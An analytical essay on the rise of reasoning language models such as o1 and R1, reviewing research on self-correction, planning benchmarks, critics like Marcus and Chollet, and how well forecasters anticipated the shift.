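Kaiser also explained why the new models needed RL. Ordinary training calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the final error. This calculation fails for a chain of thought because the model picks one word or another, and a tiny change in the parameters doesn't produce a slightly different word. A policy gradient, which STaR approximates, avoids this problem by adjusting only the probability of the words the model wrote.

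He traces the benefit to computing power in a strict sense. A transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the length of the text. A model that thinks can lengthen the text as much as it needs. With a question of 100 tokens and 10,000 tokens of thought, the comparisons increase by a factor of about

$$\left(\frac{10{,}100}{100}\right)^2 \approx 10{,}000$$

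and the model decides for itself how much of this to use. He believes that models with more computing power of this kind learn from less data. His evidence is that OpenAI trained its reasoning models on a collection of mathematics and coding problems that was tiny compared with the internet, and their AIME scores still rose far above GPT-4o's.

Even so, Kaiser did not expect the result. He said that when the work began, reaching 80% on the AIME felt as if it would be "very, very hard". If a developer of the model thought so, it would be unfair to fault an outsider who predicted in 2022 that this kind of training would help but didn't say by how much.

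Brown also said that many of his colleagues working on reasoning and RL cared mainly about data, as Kaiser did. They believed OpenAI would run out of text before it ran out of computers, and they were more interested in methods that learned more from less data than in letting a model think longer. Even after the results of autumn 2023, his colleagues disagreed about whether the method would work beyond a few kinds of problem, and about money. OpenAI was smaller then and short of computers, so anything it gave to reasoning had to come from other work.

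One of Brown's colleagues left OpenAI for a competing laboratory after OpenAI had found the method but before it announced o1. The colleague later told Brown that the Strawberry models had not seemed like such a big deal. Seeing how people at the new laboratory reacted to the announcement changed the colleague's mind, and the laboratory turned its research towards reasoning. This person had seen the work from inside and still underestimated it, which suggests that forecasters needed more than access to the facts.

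The podcast's hosts believe that GPT-4 had to come first, but admit that this is an untested hypothesis. Brown takes a milder view. He thinks reasoning models "could have happened earlier", but that the same training on GPT-2 would have achieved almost nothing, just as a pigeon wouldn't get better at chess by thinking about it for a thousand years.

GPT-3 falls between them. RL on final answers needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and by Kaiser's figure the models of that period solved about a third of GSM8K. Even if a model could only ever solve the same third, it would have had thousands of problems to learn from. Uesato and colleagues did get gains this way in 2022 with a model less than half the size of GPT-3, but they tried only school problems. It is less clear whether a GPT-3-class model could have gone on to learn competition mathematics, where it would at first have failed nearly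 every attempt. The early experiments at DeepSeek suggest that it might well have stalled.

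## Written doubts, and forecasts that left reasoning out

In the year before o1's release, researchers published careful experiments in which more reasoning did little for a language model or made its answers worse. Well-known critics argued that the approach would not generalise, and forecasts of progress usually relied on larger models. Most of these doubts concerned models that nobody had trained to reason, so several were correct about those models but gave the wrong impression of what was coming.

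### Models that could not correct themselves

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes". Eleven months earlier, on 3 October 2023, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, Google DeepMind) had reported that the language models of the time could not do this. The researchers had a model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again with the review in the prompt. They allowed up to two rounds of review and revision.

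Earlier papers had reported large gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues found that those experiments had used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model revised only wrong answers. With that help, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. Much of this gain could come from guessing. A model told that its answer is wrong can guess among the other four options and, if that guess is wrong, among the remaining three. Two such guesses would find the right option for half of the 24.2% of questions it had missed, raising its score to 87.9%.

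Without that help, accuracy fell. These are the percentages correct:

| | First answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters), GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-4 and Llama-2 answered only 200 questions from each set, so GPT-4's drop on GSM8K was 13 questions. But scores fell for every model, and rewording the review prompt did not reverse the drop.

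The researchers' explanation was that the models could not tell which of their answers were right. Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let $P$ be the share of first answers that are right, $c$ the chance that a review repairs a wrong answer, and $f$ the chance that it spoils a right one. Accuracy after the review is

$$P' = P(1-f) + (1-P)\,c$$

which is higher than $P$ only if $c/f$ is greater than $P/(1-P)$. For GPT-4 on GSM8K, $P/(1-P)$ is about 21, so a review helps only if it is at least 21 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The better the model, the more accurate its checking has to be. The earlier calculation of what checking adds to Gwern's toy model assumed that $f$ was zero.

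Huang and colleagues also tested debate, in which three copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and a simple majority vote scored 88.2%. The extra computation helped, but the gain came from voting and not from the criticism.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" tested only prompting, not training a model to review its work, and the "Yet" in its title left open that the result could change. The paper recommended using outside feedback wherever it exists, such as the result of running a program, and called it promising to design models that learn from such feedback. RL on chain of thought fits that advice. A model solving a new problem doesn't have the correct answer, but the answer is available during training, which can use it to teach the model when to change its mind. Read as a forecast, the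 title would have been badly wrong by September 2024, though the paper's advice was on the right track.

Other researchers had reached mixed conclusions by the summer of 2024. A June paper was titled *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, but the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* agreed with Huang's team and found that self-correction without feedback often fails and can lower accuracy.

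Google DeepMind resolved much of the conflict in the month OpenAI announced o1. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first confirmed the problem. When they prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its solutions to MATH problems, its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. The model fixed about 10% of its wrong answers but changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones. After they fine-tuned it on its own successful corrections, in the style of STaR, its accuracy still fell, from 55.4% to 41.2%. Adding examples in which the model rightly left a correct answer alone prevented the drop, but accuracy rose by only 0.4 points.

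RL worked better once the researchers had addressed one problem. A model rewarded only for its final answer tends to learn to give the best first answer it can and then leave it unchanged. They therefore first trained the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's, then trained both attempts with an extra reward for improving between them. The untrained model lost 11.2 points between its first and second attempts, while the trained model gained about 4.4, a difference of 15.6 points. The gain is modest, but Huang had found a loss. R1-Zero later learned to check its work from outcome rewards without these extra steps, perhaps because it revised within one long chain of thought instead of giving a separate first answer.

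Denny Zhou, the last-named author of Huang's paper, had never been a sceptic about reasoning. He founded the reasoning team at Google Brain, and in his April 2024 slides, *LLM Reasoning*, he named reasoning as the thing missing from machine learning. After o1, in a 2025 Stanford lecture, *Large Language Model Reasoning*, he described RL on a model's own solutions as a simple idea that works very well, and said that a reliable way to check answers matters more than the choice of RL algorithm. Xinyun Chen, who shared first authorship with Huang, lectured on the same subject in January 2025. A listener's notes, *Inference-Time Techniques for LLM Reasoning* (2025), record rapid progress since September 2024, most impressively in competitive mathematics and coding. This progress did not require either of them to retract the paper's claims, which were about the models of 2023.

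### Chains of thought and stacks of blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University had a broader objection. They thought language models answer by a kind of approximate recall, and that written reasoning only makes the recall look like thought. Four months before o1, *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this with Blocksworld, a standard automated planning problem in which the model is given a description of some blocks and must list the moves that put them into a required arrangement. A program can check any plan exactly, and researchers can make the problems as large as they like.

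The simplest version starts with every block on the table and asks for a single stack in a given order. The model only has to find the bottom block and add the others one at a time. The researchers wrote prompts with worked examples of two or three blocks, some explaining a method for any Blocksworld problem and others only the method for this simple version, and tested them on stacks of 3 to 20 blocks. GPT-4 solved these shares of 261 problems:

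| Prompt | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 |
| Examples that explain why each move is legal | 6.9 |
| Examples of a method for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3 |
| Examples of the method for this version only | 59.3 |

Stechly and colleagues wrote that only the narrowest prompt came close to the full improvement. Their results for chain of thought were better than that suggests, because the general method reached 51.3% with GPT-4 and beat the narrow one with Claude 3 Opus (37.1% against 24.5%). Their stronger finding is that, with every prompt, accuracy dropped sharply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, although the method is the same at any height.

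They found the same thing on tasks that earlier papers had used to show the benefits of chain of thought. In Zhou's test, for example, the model joins the last letters of a list of words, and the gain from written reasoning disappeared as the lists got longer. Examples with wrong reasoning worked almost as well as correct ones (48.2% against 51.1%), which suggests that the model was copying the form of the examples more than the method.

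Their arithmetic test challenges Gwern's toy model, in which long problems fail because small errors accumulate. Models had to simplify long expressions made of single-digit sums, which involve only 118 different single steps. GPT-4 and four other models got all 118 right when tested separately, yet their accuracy on long expressions collapsed. In the toy model, the chance of solving a problem with $n$ steps is $P^n$, where $P$ is the chance of getting each step right, so a model that never fails a step should never fail a problem. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to learn the procedure. However, a step inside a long expression is harder than the same sum on its own, because the model also has to find the right pair of numbers and copy the rest correctly, so the reliability per step could still have been below 100% in the long expressions.

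Like Huang's experiments, the paper tested existing models without further training. It showed that a few examples in a prompt do not teach a model a general method, but it did not test whether training on thousands of rewarded attempts could.

The group tested that within a week of o1's release. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, ran o1-preview on the planning problems they had used on every major language model since 2022. "Mystery" Blocksworld is the same puzzle with misleading names for the blocks and moves, and the random version uses meaningless strings:

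| | Best earlier model (%) | o1-preview (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 62.6 | 97.8 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4.3 | 52.8 |
| Mystery Blocksworld, random names | 0 | 37.3 |
| Blocksworld, plans of 20 or more steps | not reported | 23.6 |

They called the improvement "quantum" but also reported the model's remaining failures. Of 100 problems that had no solution, o1-preview recognised 27 as unsolvable and wrote complete but impossible plans for 54. Running 100 problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview, compared with $0.65 with GPT-4o. An ordinary planning program solved every solvable problem in about a quarter of a second each. In October, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) added a transport puzzle, and o1-preview solved 94% of the ordinary version and 52% of the disguised one.

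Their warning about length held up, but their larger claim did less well. They wrote that they and many others had argued that "standard" language models were unlikely to achieve System 2 reasoning. They kept this claim by putting o1 in a new category, the "large reasoning model", which they thought had a fundamentally different design. But R1 has the same kind of network as other language models, and DeepSeek got it to reason through further training. They were right if "language model" means a finished model with a clever prompt, but wrong if it means the type of network, as their explanation in terms of recall suggests.

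### Marcus and Chollet

Gary Marcus responded to the Q\* reports within a day or so. Marcus (2023) had no details of the method to criticise, so he argued from the record of earlier breakthroughs. He wrote that most of them work in some settings but not in others. Each advance in driverless cars had looked good at first, but none had produced a car that could be moved from California to Sicily or Mumbai and drive safely. When OpenAI announced in 2019 that a robot hand could solve a Rubik's cube, Marcus objected that it had worked with one special cube, fitted with sensors, in a laboratory. OpenAI closed its robotics division a year or two later.

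This is a reasonable way to judge a rumour. He also granted that OpenAI "could in fact have a breakthrough that fundamentally changes the world", that past hype does not guarantee future failure, and that he did not know enough about Q\* to judge. He concluded only that it was not yet among his worries. He expected the advance to work in some places and not others, which fits o1's uneven results. But he gave no reason to think it would work in mathematics, and he underrated how much would follow. He has continued to dispute claims that such models amount to general intelligence, a question that o1's scores could not settle.

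François Chollet, then at Google, made the most developed argument, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024. He had designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system can learn something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising other puzzles helps little. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy, but language models did badly on them. Chollet took this as evidence that the models store a vast number of procedures and retrieve the nearest one. In his view, making them larger adds procedures but not the ability to build a new one when needed. He thought progress would need a neural network to guide a search over possible programs.

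One part of his argument failed, and another was close to a prediction of o1. Like the planning researchers, he was describing models that answer without much deliberation. He said that a system must do some real work on each new problem when it encounters one, which is a claim about test-time compute. But he expected a search program outside the model to do that work, and did not propose that RL could teach the model to do it in writing.

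Chollet's doubts seemed safe for three months after o1, as o1-preview scored about 21% on his ARC test, level with an ordinary model from Anthropic. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3. According to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post from the following month, o3 scored 88%, compared with 75% for the average paid online worker, at a cost of around $3,000 per puzzle. Chollet called the result a surprising and important advance and said that o3 could adapt to new tasks as earlier models could not, though he did not consider it general intelligence. He changed his view of the models quickly and publicly after this result, which most forecasters on either side have not done when their tests contradicted them.

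### A disagreement about search

In mid-2024, people on a forum about AI risk argued over whether language models can reason in general or only recall, since the answer would affect how soon they expected very capable AI. One participant doubted that the models could reason in general, mainly because he thought they were "inherently bad at search tasks over a new domain". He wrote that when a model is asked for an idea, its answer resembles a mixture of web pages.

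The original poster replied with a new paper reporting signs of look-ahead in the network of Leela, the chess program McLaughlin had worked on. He also noted that larger models were scoring higher on planning problems. A third participant, a chess player, read the paper's list of limitations and objected. The researchers had found look-ahead along one line of play but had not tested whether the network compares several. In Leela a separate program does the comparing, so the network gains little by learning to do it. The original poster withdrew the paper as evidence but did not accept that the limit was fundamental.

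Both sides argued well from the evidence they had. The doubter was asking what happens inside the network in a single pass, and the chess evidence supported him on that. Neither he nor the others in this exchange considered a model that learns to search in its written output, by making an attempt, detecting that it fails and trying another. The chess player came closest when he said that a transformer could probably search, but only inefficiently when prompted, which left open what training might do.

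### Forecasts built on larger training runs

Many people who missed reasoning models expected progress to come from somewhere else, without arguing against them. In December 2024, Willison (2024), in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, summarised an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl on how the dominant view had changed. A year earlier, progress had seemed to come from more data, more parameters and longer training. By the end of 2024, the dominant view was that this approach had stalled and that longer thinking would take over.

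Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, wrote one of the most careful trend-based forecasts. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (June 2023), he predicted that a large model of 2030 would outperform people at coding, hacking and mathematics. He worked from scaling laws, projections of compute and data, and the pace of improvement on existing tests. His inputs did not include a method of training models to reason, and he did not need one, because extending a trend that already includes the effect of past inventions implicitly assumes that new ones will keep arriving. His prediction about mathematics now looks good, but it earns little credit as a prediction of o1.

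Forecasts based on trends can also be wrong when inventions arrive faster than before. In 2021 Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict scores on the MATH benchmark. They expected about 13% by the middle of 2022 and 50% around 2025. In June 2022, Google reached 50% with a model that had trained further on mathematical text, wrote out its working and took a majority vote among its answers. These forecasts are a better test of foresight than an essay because they had a number and a date, and they show that the forecasters underestimated how much written reasoning would help.

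Three weeks before o1, Epoch AI published a widely read study of whether training runs could keep growing until 2030. It examined power, chips, data and the time signals take to cross a data centre, and concluded that a run as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2 would probably be feasible. A year earlier, Epoch had estimated how far more computation at answering time could substitute for training, but it had not yet combined the two lines of work in a single forecast. Aschenbrenner was unusual in including both larger training runs and longer thinking in one account.

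Forecasting platforms allow a more direct check because they record what many people expected before and after an event. If reasoning models had come as a shock, the forecast dates for very capable AI should have become much earlier. The forum post that reported o3's score also looked at two platforms. On Metaculus, the forecast for "strong AGI" moved about a year earlier, to mid-2031, when o3 launched. On Manifold, the forecast for a similar question moved from 2030 to 2029. The Metaculus forecast had varied between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023, so a one-year change is within its usual range.

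The post's author suggested that forecasters may already have allowed for the effect, because chain of thought, even with RL, "is not a new technology". That is possible, but other explanations fit the numbers equally well. Forecasters may have thought that exam scores are weak evidence of general intelligence, or they may have expected some breakthrough every year or two without knowing which. The questions were about an event years away, and any one advance can shift the forecast date of such an event by only a limited amount. A question about the best AIME score at the end of 2024 would have been much more informative.

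Even after o3, informed people disagreed about what had happened. One commenter on the post, apparently Gwern, thought o1's main use would be to produce training data for its successors, with each model learning from the problems the previous one had solved. He added that until the ability carried over to very different tasks, the new training might be a trick that raises test scores once before progress returns to normal.

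### What a list of successes leaves out

The warning about hindsight that followed the Q\* leak applies to any collection of statements that came true. Researchers call thousands of directions promising each year, and a collection made afterwards includes only the few that succeeded.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 research directions pay off. One writer praises all 1,000, and another praises 100, including 16 of the 20. In a list of successful predictions compiled afterwards, the first writer would have 20 entries and the second 16. But only 2% of the first writer's predictions were right, no better than picking at random, compared with 16% of the second's. Seeing that the second writer predicted better requires counting the failures too.

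Some methods that failed were very similar to the idea that worked. Huang and colleagues examined four earlier methods that had a model improve its answer by spending longer on it, and found a flaw in the evaluation of each. Two had used the correct answers, debate did worse than a plain vote, and one had started from an unclear prompt. Someone who said in mid-2023 that models would improve by thinking longer could have meant any of these methods, or tree search.

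Marcus's argument has the same flaw in reverse. He was looking for disappointments, and he chose the driverless cars and the robot hand but not AlphaGo. His examples show that breakthroughs can disappoint, but not how often they do, which is what a reader of the Q\* reports needed to know.

Memory is another source of bias. Zhou admitted in his Stanford lecture that he first thought the paper on "Let's think step by step" was a joke, until he tried the phrase on Google's own model and it worked. Few people volunteer such stories, so wrong first impressions mostly go unrecorded. Experts also disagree about who came first. Zhou named a January 2024 paper by ByteDance researchers as the earliest academic work on this kind of RL that he had noticed, although Uesato and colleagues had rewarded language models for correct final answers in 2022. He believed that several institutions had found the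 idea independently. If so, the idea was less obscure than any one paper's history suggests, and having had it is less remarkable.

Statements by people inside the companies are even weaker evidence. Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl argued that insiders have a commercial interest in what they say about progress, and that this interest has influenced their statements before. An executive who promises better reasoning next year is partly advertising, and would have said something similar if the research had been going badly.

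A fair sample would be chosen without regard to which predictions came true. Someone could take every paper on language models accepted at one large conference in 2022, write down each direction described as promising and the strength of the claim, and only then check which directions had succeeded by September 2024. The criteria for success would have to be fixed beforehand, and the person applying them should not know who made each claim. The sample of forecasters would be everyone who published a dated forecast of AI's future between 2021 and o1's release, including those who never mentioned reasoning.

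Even this would miss that a direction can fail in 2022 for lack of compute and succeed two years later. DeepSeek's first trials of RL on small models failed, and a sample that ended then would have counted the method that produced R1 among the mistaken ideas.
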